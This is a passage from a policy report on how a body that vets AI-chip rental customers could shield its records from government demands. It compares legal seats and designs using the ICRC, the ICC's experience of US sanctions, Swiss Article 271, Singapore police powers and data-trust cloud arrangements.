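Bodies protected by treaty are ordinarily created by states. A French ordinance (Journal officiel de la République française, 2022) defines an international organisation as an institution that is created by an international agreement, consists of states, and has its own legal personality. A charity founded by researchers and cloud companies would not meet the first two conditions.

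The ICRC would fail them too, because it began in 1863 as a private association under Swiss law and Swiss citizens still make up its governing assembly. Switzerland nevertheless recognised its international legal personality in a 1993 agreement, whose protection of archives has also covered data since 2021. France passed a special law for it in 2003. More than 110 states now give it privileges and immunities, many modelled on the UN's.

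These states were recognising a role they had already given the ICRC in the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also has an unusually strong claim to secrecy, because armies would not let its staff into their prisons if the staff might later testify against them. According to the preamble to the Luxembourg agreement, it is the only body with a privilege under international law to withhold information about its work from court proceedings. Checking who rents chips is useful, but no treaty assigns the job to anyone, and governments could do it themselves.

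The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria may be a closer precedent. It started in 2002 as a Swiss foundation, with governments, charities and companies on its board. Switzerland gave it a headquarters agreement within three years, and President Bush designated it under the 1945 act in 2006. So a new organisation can obtain this status quickly when rich governments fund the organisation and want it to succeed.

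A vetting body would need a public function, preferably one set out in a treaty. If its only job were to help companies comply with the November 2026 export rule, other countries could fairly call it an American contractor. A treaty in which several states agreed to accept its findings would give them a reason to protect its independence. The body might save time by becoming a unit of an existing international organisation, since the court in the Padma Bridge case treated the World Bank's investigators as covered by the bank's immunities. But the court found a basis for the investigators' work in the bank's founding treaties, so the parent organisation's treaty would have to provide a basis for compute vetting too.

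The headquarters agreement could follow Luxembourg's closely, but with a longer notice period and an appeal process for customers. Getting other countries to recognize the records' protection would be much harder. The states most likely to demand the files are the United States, China and the countries where the chips are, and each would have to give up a power it may want to use. The US Commerce Department would have to accept the body's conclusions without being able to subpoena the records behind them, and China would have to let its citizens on the staff refuse to answer its intelligence officers.

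The United States would probably ask for a way to check the body's work in return. Inspectors from several member states could, for example, read a random sample of files on the body's premises without taking copies. A government that accepted these terms could still pressure the body through sanctions, which don't require access to its records.

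## The International Criminal Court: pressure through sanctions and suppliers

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has most of the treaty protection a vetting body could hope for. On 9 October 2026 the United States put the entire court on the sanctions list it uses for terrorist groups and drug cartels, without asking the court for any documents.

### The court and the American objection

The ICC, based in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It exists under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty that took effect in July 2002 and has 125 member states. An agreement among its members and a headquarters agreement with the Netherlands make its archives inviolable.

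The United States never joined the court and mainly objects to whom it can prosecute. The court can try citizens of member states for crimes committed anywhere, and anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory, as van den Berg explains in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). Afghanistan is a member, so the court was able to investigate American forces there. In November 2024 it also issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel, which is not a member either.

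President Trump responded on 6 February 2025 with Executive Order 14203, which declared the court's actions against the United States and Israel a national emergency. That declaration let him use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind the Treasury's subpoenas to SWIFT. The administration argues that the court threatens state sovereignty by claiming authority over citizens of countries that never ratified its treaty, according to Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026). The court's supporters answer that any country can try a foreigner for a crime committed on its soil, and can share that power with an international court. The EU adds that the ICC acts only when a country is unwilling or unable to investigate genuinely, according to The Brussels Times's *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system*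 (2026).

### How sanctions on a person work

When the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds a person to its sanctions list, American banks and companies must freeze any of the person's property they hold, and no American may provide the person with money, goods or services. The criminal penalty for breaking these rules is up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, a Justice Info article. The government can also impose civil fines without proving intent.

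The ban applies to Americans, but the order also lets the government list foreigners who give a listed person material support. Foreign banks also worry because most dollar payments pass through American banks. The French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay about $8.9 billion for handling dollar payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, booked a hotel room in France through the American company Expedia after the United States sanctioned him. He said in EenVandaag's *Internationaal Strafhof staat onder zware Amerikaanse druk, maar zet door* (2026) that he lost the reservation 12 hours later.

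Before it listed the court itself, the United States had used the order against 17 people and organisations, according to Mr. Sanctions' blog post *October 9, 2026* (2026). Thirteen were judges or officials of the court. The others were a United Nations human rights expert and three Palestinian human rights groups that had worked with the court. An outside researcher who helped a vetting body trace a company's owners could be sanctioned in the same way.

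### The prosecutor's email

Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor, was the first person on the list. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied this and said the company had never stopped serving the court, according to Justice Info.

Both accounts can be true. A Microsoft spokesperson said at the time that the company had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the court's "sanctioned official". So the court remained a customer while Khan lost his account. The public statements don't establish whether Microsoft or the court decided to disconnect him.

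For a vetting body, it hardly matters whether Microsoft or the court cut off Khan's email. Microsoft risked penalties if it kept serving him, so the court was in a poor position to insist that it continue. If the United States sanctioned the vetting body's director, an American email company would have the same reason to close the director's account, and no judge would need to approve it.

### Leaving Microsoft

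The court came to depend on American suppliers when few people there saw a risk in it. Herman von Hebel, who became its registrar, or chief administrator, in 2013, told Justice Info that the suppliers' nationality was not yet a topic of discussion. In 2022 the court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company, for software to store and analyse evidence. A year later the prosecutor's office began using eVault, a cloud service from a Boston company, as its central evidence store.

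On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Zendis, a German government-owned company. The change involved about 1,800 workstations, according to heise's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. By September 2026 the court had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Anyone may run and modify open-source code, so the court could keep using openDesk even if Zendis withdrew support.

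The court could replace its office software more easily than Relativity, which its prosecutors use to handle evidence. If Relativity had to stop serving the court, prosecutors could be unable to use their own evidence, even if no American official had read it. Reuters reported in 2025 that the court was backing up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with it. Encryption would not prevent this kind of loss, so a vetting body would also need copies of its files that it could open without its cloud provider.

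Russia has also sanctioned the court's president (Shelton, 2026, *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer*). The court does not depend on Russian banks or software, so these sanctions give its suppliers little reason to stop serving it.

### Banks, insurers and staff

The court cannot replace its bank with open-source software. ANP reported that the court paid employees months in advance to limit payroll problems and found emergency solutions for banking and health insurance. The ban on providing services to Khan also applied to the court's American employees, although he was their boss. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that lawyers had warned them they could face arrest if they returned to the United States.

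Some suppliers refuse more business than the law requires, which lawyers call over-compliance. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of campaign groups, reports in its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) that European companies have done this, though it names none. The claim is plausible because a supplier earns little from one customer and could lose its American business if its lawyers misread the rules.

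In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the US government from penalising two American human rights advocates for helping the ICC, because the sanctions order probably violated their right to free speech. Three ICC judges are suing to overturn the order and their own listings under it, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Foreigners working abroad have weaker constitutional rights, so a vetting body could not count on the Maine ruling to protect its Swiss or Chinese staff.

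### Sanctions on the whole court

On 13 July 2026 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, announced a campaign to "dismantle" the ICC, as the Zoryan Institute recounts. On 18 August he announced sanctions on the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and on Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer from Senegal.

OFAC listed the court itself on 9 October and issued four general licences the same day. These are published permissions that anyone may use. Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) describes one that lets the court receive its members' contributions, pay staff and buy insurance until 7 April 2027. Another allows telecommunications, cloud services and business software. The remaining two cover pensions and certain detainees.

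The software licence has no end date, according to a report in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant relayed by Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and the court has a warrant out for Vladimir Putin, but Legal 500 also gives no end date for the licence. A State Department spokesperson told de Volkskrant that the United States often makes exceptions that suit its economic and security interests. The court might therefore have been able to keep Microsoft. But OFAC can withdraw a general licence at any time, and the court began moving away from Microsoft a year before this licence existed.

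Payments are now the more urgent problem. EenVandaag reported on 28 November that ABN AMRO, the Dutch bank through which the court pays its staff, is threatening to close the court's accounts. Dirk Gotink, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warned that the court might then be unable to pay for witness protection. He proposed moving its account to the Dutch central bank or the European Central Bank, which could keep making payments while governments argued. This is probably the most useful idea in the debate, and a vetting body could ask for such an account in its headquarters agreement.

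### Europe's response and the blocking statute

The Dutch government had been talking to the court's suppliers since at least December 2025 to discourage them from over-complying with the sanctions. In October 2026 it pressed the EU to prepare protective measures, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Foreign Minister urges EU backing for ICC, pushes blocking statute* (2026). On 3 December Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told the court's annual meeting that the Netherlands wanted to reverse the sanctions and prevent new ones, as Darroch reported in *Berendsen says Netherlands will fight US sanctions against ICC* (2026).

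The EU's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the foreign sanctions laws listed in its annex, and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. The French law that OVHcloud relied on instead restricts the release of records. The European Commission could add Executive Order 14203 to the statute's annex, as Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025) recommends. Al-Haq would benefit directly, since it is one of the three Palestinian groups under sanctions.

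Belgium, France, Spain, Slovenia and the European Parliament had asked the Commission to use the statute before the United States listed the whole court, according to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort on 9 November, and the Commission gave no date for a decision, as EconoTimes reported in *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). The Commission had not acted by early December.

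Supporters want to use the EU's blocking statute to give European companies a legal duty to keep serving the court, which would make over-compliance riskier. But a bank would face penalties in Europe if it closed the court's account and possible penalties in America if it kept it open, and it would fear the American ones more. SWIFT suspended Iranian banks in 2018 despite the statute. In 2021, after Deutsche Telekom cancelled an Iranian bank's telephone contracts, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can generally end such a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying American sanctions, it must prove otherwise. The Court of Justice also told judges to consider whether keeping the contract would cost the company too much.

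The statute would bind Microsoft's subsidiaries incorporated in the EU, but not their American parent company. On its own, it would probably not stop ABN AMRO from dropping the court as a client. It would be more useful alongside a central-bank account, because smaller suppliers with no American business could rely on the statute at little risk.

Kallas's caution is reasonable while talks with the United States might succeed. But the Commission would have to act by early February to be reasonably sure of having a change to the annex in force by the 7 April deadline, because the European Parliament and the member governments normally have two months to object.

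### Pressure without a demand for records

An organisation with immunity can respond to a subpoena by citing its treaty. The ICC could not respond to the sanctions this way, because they work through orders to its bank, its software suppliers and anyone else who deals with it. Those companies have no immunity, and the United States never joined the treaties that protect the court. The Netherlands has kept its promise not to search the archives, but that promise does not oblige ABN AMRO to risk a fine. The court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, does not blame the banks and insurers. He told EenVandaag that carrying geopolitical risk is not their job and that the states which founded the court must keep it working.

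Sanctions could still lead to disclosure. Van den Berg reported that the United States wants the ICC to give up its power over citizens of non-member states, and that several diplomats have said privately that the court's power to prosecute those states' serving leaders could be "clarified". The United States might want a customer's file from a vetting body, and could offer a licence in return. The body's board could then release the file without anyone breaching the file's inviolability. A founding treaty that gave the board no power to release files would make this harder, though the United States could still press the member states to amend it.

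In some ways the court's experience overstates the danger to a vetting body. The ICC claims the power to put American soldiers and an allied prime minister on trial, whereas a vetting body would check ownership papers for regulators and could not arrest anyone. The United States wants the court to stop working, but it would have a use for the body's conclusions. Sanctioning the body would also hurt American compute providers, which could no longer pay for its checks. An annoyed administration would probably begin by rejecting the body's conclusions.

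The risk of sanctions would grow if the body refused to show American officials a file that they thought would expose chip smuggling to China. A president could accuse it of protecting the smugglers, and the national emergency declared in 2023 over Chinese technology might provide a legal basis for sanctions. The body would also have fewer allies than the ICC, which may lose its bank even though all 27 EU countries are members.

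China could also use sanctions. In 2021 it sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, and barred its staff from entering the country. A vetting body could do without a Chinese bank, but it would need Chinese company records and customers willing to send it their documents, and Beijing could cut off both.

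## The same demands tested against different seats and legal forms

An organisation's ability to refuse a government depends on whether it can afford a legal fight and keep operating, as well as on the law of its seat. A treaty protects the International Criminal Court's archives, but the court may still lose its bank account. Microsoft had a weaker legal case for withholding emails stored in Dublin, but it could pay lawyers for more than four years and stay in business whatever the judges decided.

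A vetting body could credibly resist a government's demand if it had a legal ground for refusing, learned of the demand in time to use that ground, had both the money and a reason to go to court, and could survive whatever the government did next. Missing any one of these four conditions could make its resistance fail. For example, a body in Geneva with an excellent legal defence could not use it if a supplier had already handed over the file under a secrecy order.

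Fines could quickly use up the body's money. If it vetted 1,000 customers a year and charged each $5,000, its annual income would be $5 million. A fine of $50,000 a day, the rate that American judges set for Marc Rich and the Chinese banks, would consume that in 100 days. The body would need a large reserve, or a host state that had promised in writing to cover its fines and legal costs.

The body might also choose not to contest a demand. SWIFT's board complied with the US Treasury's subpoenas after its lawyers advised that a challenge would probably fail. A board elected by compute providers would often make the same choice, because those providers need American chips and export licences.

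Four demands make a reasonable test of any design:

- An American grand jury wants the file on a Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen, and a judge forbids whoever receives the subpoena to tell the customer.
- A Chinese intelligence officer approaches an analyst whose parents live in Chengdu, or a Chinese cloud company that is a member of the body.
- Police in the host state order the body to produce a file for a fraud investigation.
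- The US Commerce Department threatens to stop accepting the body's conclusions unless it can read the files behind them.

Switzerland and Singapore are the obvious candidates for a seat outside the United States, China and the EU. Swiss law gives the body far more legal means of resisting governments' demands for its records.

### Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code

In 1935 a Gestapo agent lured Berthold Jacob, a German Jewish journalist, into a trap and abducted him from Switzerland to Germany. The Swiss government responded with an emergency decree against foreign agents, which became Article 271(1) of the Criminal Code in 1942. *Article 271 (1) of the Swiss Criminal Code* (Fischer and Hondius, 2022) divides the offence into four elements: performing an act that Swiss law reserves for a public authority, for a foreign state, on Swiss territory, and without Swiss permission.

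The first element covers many acts, because in Switzerland gathering evidence is a court's job. An American lawyer who collects documents in Zurich for a trial in New York may be committing a crime, even though the same work is routine in the United States. The maximum sentence is normally three years in prison. The English text in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) extends the offence to anyone who "facilitates" such acts, so a director who approved the release of a file could be liable along with the employee who sent it.

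In 1988 the Swiss Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Zurich lawyer who had interviewed bank employees for a client facing criminal proceedings in Australia. A more recent case, closer to a vetting body's position, involved the chairman of a Swiss asset management company who wanted to settle with the US Department of Justice over clients who might have evaded American tax. The department would not request the client files through legal assistance, so he flew to the United States with 109 of them on a USB stick. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and fine of 10,000 Swiss francs (Müller 2021, *New Precedent Does Not Provide Clear Guidance On The Boundaries*).

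The court reasoned that people in Switzerland may give a foreign authority only information that is theirs to disclose, which excludes non-public information that identifies third parties. The company's clients had entrusted their papers to it under contract. The same would apply to a compute customer's shareholder list. Some of the asset manager's files also existed in another country, but this made no difference because copies were in Switzerland and he had started his journey there.

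The body could thus give an American judge better evidence that it faced a real penalty for complying than OVHcloud could under the French statute. Fischer and Hondius report 35 recorded sanctions under Article 271 between 1976 and 2017. That is less than one a year, and a fine of 10,000 francs is small, but the courts did punish the asset manager even though he was trying to spare his company an American prosecution.

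Article 271 also covers company information, which European privacy law mostly leaves out. According to Bär & Karrer's *Managing Swiss Data Protection and Secrecy Laws in Cross-Border Investigations* (2026), the revised Swiss privacy act no longer treats company information as personal data, and it allows people to send personal data to a foreign authority when necessary to pursue or defend a legal claim. Without Article 271, a Swiss seat would give the body little more protection than a Belgian one.

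### How Switzerland could give way

The Swiss government can grant permits for acts that Article 271 otherwise forbids. Müller writes that the authorities usually handle applications pragmatically and, if necessary, at short notice. This is convenient for companies, but it also means the United States can press the Swiss government to grant a permit. In February 2009 the Swiss financial regulator ordered UBS, the country's largest bank, to give American authorities the details of more than 250 clients, because it feared that an American indictment would destroy the bank. The Swiss Supreme Court later ruled that the regulator had been entitled to give the order. Switzerland might give up a small foundation's records more readily than it gave up those of UBS.

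A host state that strictly limits disclosure can also weaken the body's position in an American court. Swiss authorities generally lift bank secrecy for foreign prosecutors only if the conduct would also be a crime in Switzerland, according to Bär & Karrer. Forging ownership papers would meet that test, but renting chips to a company with a parent in Shenzhen probably would not, since the rule against it is American. If Switzerland refused a treaty request on that ground, the American judge would have no alternative to ordering the body itself to produce the file, and the lack of an alternative was one of the main reasons the Chinese banks lost.

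The body's ordinary work might break Article 271. Its analysts in Geneva would question customers and collect documents so that an American agency could decide on export licences, which is close to what the Zurich lawyer did. Swiss guidelines are more relaxed where a person can refuse without serious consequences. Customers would be cooperating voluntarily, but one that refused would lose access to chips, and its shareholders might never have agreed to cooperate. The body should have a permit before it starts vetting customers, and the permit should cover only its conclusions.

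Swiss law may also change. The Federal Office of Justice has studied a possible CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Switzerland foresees risks in potential US Cloud Act executive agreement* reports that the office saw a danger to the EU's recognition of Swiss data protection. In a separate report on the EU's electronic evidence rules, the office advised Switzerland to revise its own law and then seek agreements with other countries, according to eucrim's *Report on Impact of E-evidence Package on Switzerland*. Either kind of agreement could give foreign authorities new ways to obtain data from Swiss cloud suppliers.

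Article 271 does not stop Swiss police from demanding the body's records. Article 265 of the *Swiss Criminal Procedure Code* (Lawbrary, 2007) requires anyone holding an item that the authorities want to seize to hand it over. The main exceptions are for the accused, people with a right to refuse to testify, and companies that would incriminate themselves. A vetting body holding papers about someone else's fraud would not normally qualify for any of them.

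The body would at least have time to object. Lawbrary's text of Article 248 gives the holder three days to ask for the records to be sealed, and prosecutors may not read them in the meantime. If prosecutors still want the sealed records, a court decides. Mondaq's *Court allows prosecution authorities to copy electronic devices on seizure* reports that the Supreme Court ruled in January 2026 that the authorities may copy a seized device without waiting for the three days to pass. Copying protects the evidence against deletion, but prosecutors would then hold the body's files before a judge had considered them.

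Sealing works for lawyers and doctors because the law recognises their duty of secrecy. The current text ties a sealing request to specific limits on seizure, so a promise of secrecy in the body's charter would probably not be enough. The Swiss parliament would have to give compute analysts a right to refuse to testify. Without that right, the body could request sealing but would have few legal grounds to support the request.

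### Police powers in Singapore

Singapore has good relations with both the United States and China, efficient courts, and many of the companies a vetting body would check. However, its police can easily get the body's files. Under section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Power to order production of any document or other thing*, a police officer ranked sergeant or above can order anyone to produce documents or data that the officer considers "necessary or desirable" for an investigation. The officer does not need a judge's approval, and the order applies despite any other law on producing or giving access to documents.

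A police officer must be at least an inspector to demand customer records from a bank or other financial institution, but this small exception would not cover a vetting body. A company that disobeys an order faces a fine of up to 10,000 Singapore dollars, which the body could easily pay. An employee who disobeys an order in a serious investigation faces up to six months in prison, so the police would have more leverage if they addressed the order to the records manager.

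Storing the files abroad would not necessarily keep them from Singapore's police. When police investigate an offence for which they can arrest someone without a warrant, section 39 lets them search a computer "whether in Singapore or elsewhere" if they suspect that it contains evidence (LawPlayer's *Power to access computer*). For a computer abroad, they need the owner's consent or must get in through another lawful power, such as ordering an employee to give them the password. Police in Singapore could then log in to the body's server in Zurich. Freshfields' *Singapore quietly amends law to allow law enforcement to access overseas data* calls these powers "very broad". With the Public Prosecutor's authorisation, officers can also demand the means to decrypt files (LawPlayer's *Power to access decryption information*).

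Singapore Customs, which enforces the country's export controls, can authorise its officers to use the powers in sections 20 and 39. It would have good reason to do so, because the November 2026 rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, and Singapore's government will want to show the US government that it catches smugglers. Singaporean officers could then share a file they obtained for their own investigation with American officials through ordinary cooperation, without any American order to the body.

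Belgian and Swiss police can also obtain business records, and many people would want investigators to move quickly against a chip smuggler. But in Singapore the body would have no three-day pause before it had to comply, and section 20 would not give it a chance to persuade a judge first.

### Six designs compared

The comparison below covers six designs. Compute providers own the cooperative, as banks own SWIFT. The foundation has a board but no members or owners. The treaty organisation has a headquarters agreement like the one the Red Cross has with Luxembourg. In the last design, each country has its own body that vets local providers' customers and shares only conclusions and totals with the other bodies.

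All six bodies are assumed to hold their own encryption keys, avoid American suppliers, and work for some American providers. That work would help American courts claim power over them. The ratings are this report's own judgements, based on the laws and cases described so far. No court or government has ruled on any of these designs.

| Design | Secret American subpoena | Chinese approach to an employee or member | Host-state police order | Regulator's threat to reject conclusions |
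|---|---|---|---|---|
| American non-profit | Weak: American courts have full power over it, and no foreign law forbids disclosure | Partial: China has no power over the office but can press employees' relatives | Weak: American agencies can demand business records without probable cause | Weak: the Commerce Department can also demand the files directly |
| Belgian cooperative | Partial: EU law protects names better than company facts, and American members are easy to press | Weak: a Chinese member and its board representative are extra targets | Weak: Belgian police can search the office | Weak: members that need American chips would probably vote to open the files |
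| Swiss foundation | Partial: Article 271 forbids disclosure and Switzerland enforces it, but an American judge may order it anyway | Partial: it has no members to press, but its employees have families | Partial: it can ask for sealing, but has no clear privilege to rely on | Weak: no owner would push it to give in, but it would lose its fees |
| Singapore company | Weak: it has no general secrecy law to cite comparable to Article 271 | Partial: it can choose its shareholders, but employees remain exposed | Weak: a sergeant's order overrides other laws | Weak: it has neither a treaty nor another regulator to fall back on |
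| Treaty organisation | Strong if the United States has joined the treaty, partial if not | Partial: employees' relatives in China have no immunity | Strong: the host has promised not to search or seize | Partial: members have agreed to use its findings, but can leave |
| Linked national bodies | Partial: the American body's files are exposed, the others' less so | Partial: one employee can reveal only one country's files | Weak: each country's police can get the local files | Partial: other countries can go on using the system |

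Only the treaty organisation is rated "strong", and it is by far the hardest to create. The Swiss foundation rates highest among the designs that private founders could set up themselves. The Global Fund began as one and had a headquarters agreement within three years. A vetting body could follow the same route, provided it collected no sensitive files until the agreement was in force.

The legal form matters nearly as much as the country. Article 271 would still protect a Swiss cooperative owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, but American and Chinese officials could pressure its members. Because a Washington branch would be legally part of the foundation, opening one would bring the foundation's rating against an American subpoena close to the non-profit's.

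Linked bodies limit the damage from any single government order, but they make it harder to add up a customer's purchases. They could spot a purchase split among several countries only if they all used the same code for the customer and reported their totals somewhere. Companies already have such codes, called "legal entity identifiers", under a system regulators set up after the 2008 financial crisis. Approved organisations around the world issue the codes and record companies' parents, and a Swiss foundation in Basel coordinates the work. Those records are public, so they don't need protection from government demands. A central list of how many chips each customer rents would be secret, and governments would want it as much as they would want the bodies' files.

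No design does well against the Chinese approach to an employee, because that approach does not depend on a legal order. Limiting which records each analyst can open would help more than moving the office. All the designs are also vulnerable to the regulator's threat, since a vetting body is useless if nobody accepts its conclusions.

### Dividing control of the files

Some cloud companies have tried to resist orders by changing how they store data and who can open it. In *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* (2018), Paul Schwartz, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that the American government's access to data depends heavily on these arrangements, and he distinguishes three models.

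In a "data shard" cloud, such as the one Google ran at the time, software breaks files into pieces and moves them among data centers around the world. Google could retrieve the complete data only from the United States, so American judges treated a search of that data as domestic.

A "data localization" cloud keeps files in one country or region. This gives the customer a better argument that foreign law applies, but only if nobody in the United States can open the files. The emails Microsoft stored in Dublin did not meet that condition, since its staff in Washington state could open them.

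A "data trust" goes further by giving a separate company control over access. Microsoft (2015) announced one in Germany, with data centers in Magdeburg and Frankfurt. Deutsche Telekom was the trustee, and its subsidiary T-Systems held the encryption keys and handled every outside request for data. Microsoft built the network and supplied the software, but its engineers could see customers' data only for limited purposes such as maintenance. They had to ask T-Systems, which checked the request, gave them access only for as long as the job took, and supervised them.

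If an American court had ordered Microsoft to produce a German customer's files, the company could have argued that it lacked possession, custody or control of them. Schwartz, who acknowledges research support from Microsoft, considered this a strong argument. If it had succeeded, prosecutors would have had to seek the files from T-Systems, most likely through Germany's treaty with the United States.

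The weak point was T-Systems, which did control the files. Schwartz thought an American judge might treat it as a caretaker with a better claim to protection than a bank, but admitted that the law was unsettled. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, also owned most of T-Mobile US, one of the largest American phone companies, so it had a lot to lose in a dispute with the American government. The software firm Nextcloud also raised the possibility that a government could make Microsoft build a backdoor into its software. Nextcloud sells a competing product, but its point is fair, because a trustee that runs another company's code has to trust that code.

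The German cloud opened in September 2016 and failed commercially before any reported court decision tested it. In August 2018 Microsoft stopped accepting new customers, saying that customers' needs had shifted and that the cloud's isolation limited its flexibility and its consistency with the company's other services. Petri's *Changes to Azure Germany Operations* gives more practical reasons: existing Microsoft customers needed a second account, new features arrived late, and the service cost more. Nextcloud's *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction* describes the service as over-priced and unpopular. The cloud closed on 29 October 2021, according to Microsoft's *Azure Germany web and mobile services*.

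Schwartz had predicted that foreign customers would increasingly use such arrangements to avoid American law, but most did not value the protection enough to accept a worse service. A vetting body might accept one, since secrecy is a large part of what it offers and it would need far less computing than a German manufacturer.

A trustee would mainly protect the body against demands served on its suppliers. If an American cloud company stored the files and a Swiss trustee held the keys, a warrant served on the American company would produce only encrypted data. The body could also deal with American providers through a separate American company that had no right or technical means to open files in Geneva. But the body's own analysts must read the files to do their work, so a court with power over the body could order it to produce the files even if a trustee held the keys.

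Dividing the encryption key among several countries has a similar limit. The body could require any two of three people, for example in Geneva, Singapore and Montevideo, to act together to open an archived file, so that none of them could comply with an order alone. But files in daily use would still have to be readable, and an American judge might not readily excuse the body for failing to comply if it had deliberately made itself unable to.

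### How long to keep the files

The body cannot hand over records it has already deleted. If it created 1,000 files a year and kept each for five years, it would hold about 5,000 at any time. Deleting each file after 30 days would reduce that to about 82 (1,000 × 30 ÷ 365), so someone who seized the whole archive would get about 98 percent fewer files.

The lower figure is optimistic, because the body has to keep information on current customers up to date. If the average rental lasted six months and the body deleted each file 30 days after the rental ended, it would hold about 580 files. That is still almost 90% fewer, and an investigator would find no file on a rental from two years ago.

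American export rules limit who can do this. Part 762 of the regulations applies to anyone under American jurisdiction who takes part in an export transaction, whether for themselves or as an agent. It also applies to anyone, in any country, whom another export rule requires to keep records. They must keep relevant records, whether made or obtained, for five years. The period starts from the latest of several events, including the export, any known re-export and the end of the transaction, so they may have to keep records of a long rental for well over five years.

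Chip exporters are clearly covered, as are compute providers under American jurisdiction that take part in the export. An American non-profit that checked customers for them would probably count as their agent and have to keep its files too. A Swiss foundation's position is less clear. It would not export anything, but its work for American providers might make it an agent. The Commerce Department could settle the matter by accepting the foundation's conclusions only if the foundation kept records.

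Wherever it was based, the body would have to adopt its deletion rule before any investigation began and follow it routinely. Once an American agency has asked for a record, anyone covered by Part 762 needs the agency's written permission to destroy it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, so if the body started deleting files when it heard about a grand jury, its staff could be prosecuted.

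Deletion also creates problems for customers and regulators. Without the evidence, a company that the body wrongly failed could not challenge the decision, and an inspector could not check last year's work. The body could delete the files of customers that passed, after an outside inspector had sampled them, and keep the others until the deadline for an appeal. But the files it kept longest would then be the ones containing the most suspicions.

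### Copies in other hands

Keeping the vetting body's archive small and well defended achieves little if a provider holds the same records. Because a provider has to know whom it is billing, it will usually have the customer's contract, payment details, login times and compute usage. Under the November 2026 rule, data centers are also expected to investigate their customers, and a cautious provider would keep copies of whatever it sent to the vetting body in case the Commerce Department later asked how it had investigated them.

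American officials could get those copies with an order to the provider, which they could serve within the United States if the provider were Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Chinese officials could do the same in China with Alibaba Cloud. The customer, its bank and its lawyers also have their own papers. The body's seat would do almost nothing to protect information that these others hold.

The seat protects records that only the body holds. These would include its analysts' notes and suspicions, its record of how it reached each conclusion, and the total compute a customer had rented from all providers. If a customer had used five providers, a prosecutor could work out the total by subpoenaing all five, but would first have to identify them. Ownership papers could also be protected if customers uploaded them directly to the body and providers never received them.

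Providers would accept that arrangement only if the Commerce Department stated in its rules that a provider which relied on the body's conclusion in good faith had done its due diligence. Otherwise their lawyers would insist on seeing the evidence, and there would be two copies of every file. Such a rule could do more to keep the files secret than the choice between Geneva and Brussels.

### A regulator that has to trust the body

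The Commerce Department would therefore have to give up a source of evidence for the body's secrecy to be worth having. It is also the regulator whose trust the body needs most, and it belongs to the government best able to compel the body to hand over its files. The better the body could resist American orders, the more reason American officials would have to doubt conclusions they could not check. If it could not resist them, Chinese customers would send it as little information as possible, which would make its conclusions worse.

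Officials can check some of the body's work by reading a random sample of files on its premises. If 5 percent of its conclusions were wrong, a sample of 60 files would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.95^60). Sampling is therefore a good way to find a careless organisation, but it would probably miss a single bribe. If a corrupt analyst had approved one front company among 1,000 customers, a sample of 60 would have only a 6 percent chance of including that company's file.

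Test customers would help with both problems. The department could set up a company with a hidden Chinese parent, have it apply for compute, and see what the body reported. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used a similar test in a study published in 2012. They posed as consultants who wanted an anonymous company and sent more than 7,400 emails to businesses in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. Almost half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. If the vetting body caught 19 of 20 test companies, the department would have good evidence of its competence without learning anything about a real customer.

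An official who believed that a particular customer was smuggling chips to the Chinese military would want that customer's file, not just statistics, and would sometimes be right to want it. A body that always refused such requests would probably lose the department's acceptance, perhaps deservedly.

The body would do better to promise customers only as much confidentiality as it can deliver. Its charter could allow disclosure of a named customer's file only when a judge in the host state found good evidence of a serious offence under that state's law. Chinese customers would know the risk before they applied. American officials could seek the file this way without having to win a contempt case, and American judges would have the alternative that was missing in the Chinese banks case.

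The United States might still prefer its own subpoenas, which are faster and do not require anyone else's agreement. The body's main practical argument would be that if the department forced it to hand over one file, customers with something to hide would send it much less the following year. That argument is strongest while the department has no other good way to find out who owns the customers of US cloud companies, and it would weaken if providers learned to do the checks well themselves.
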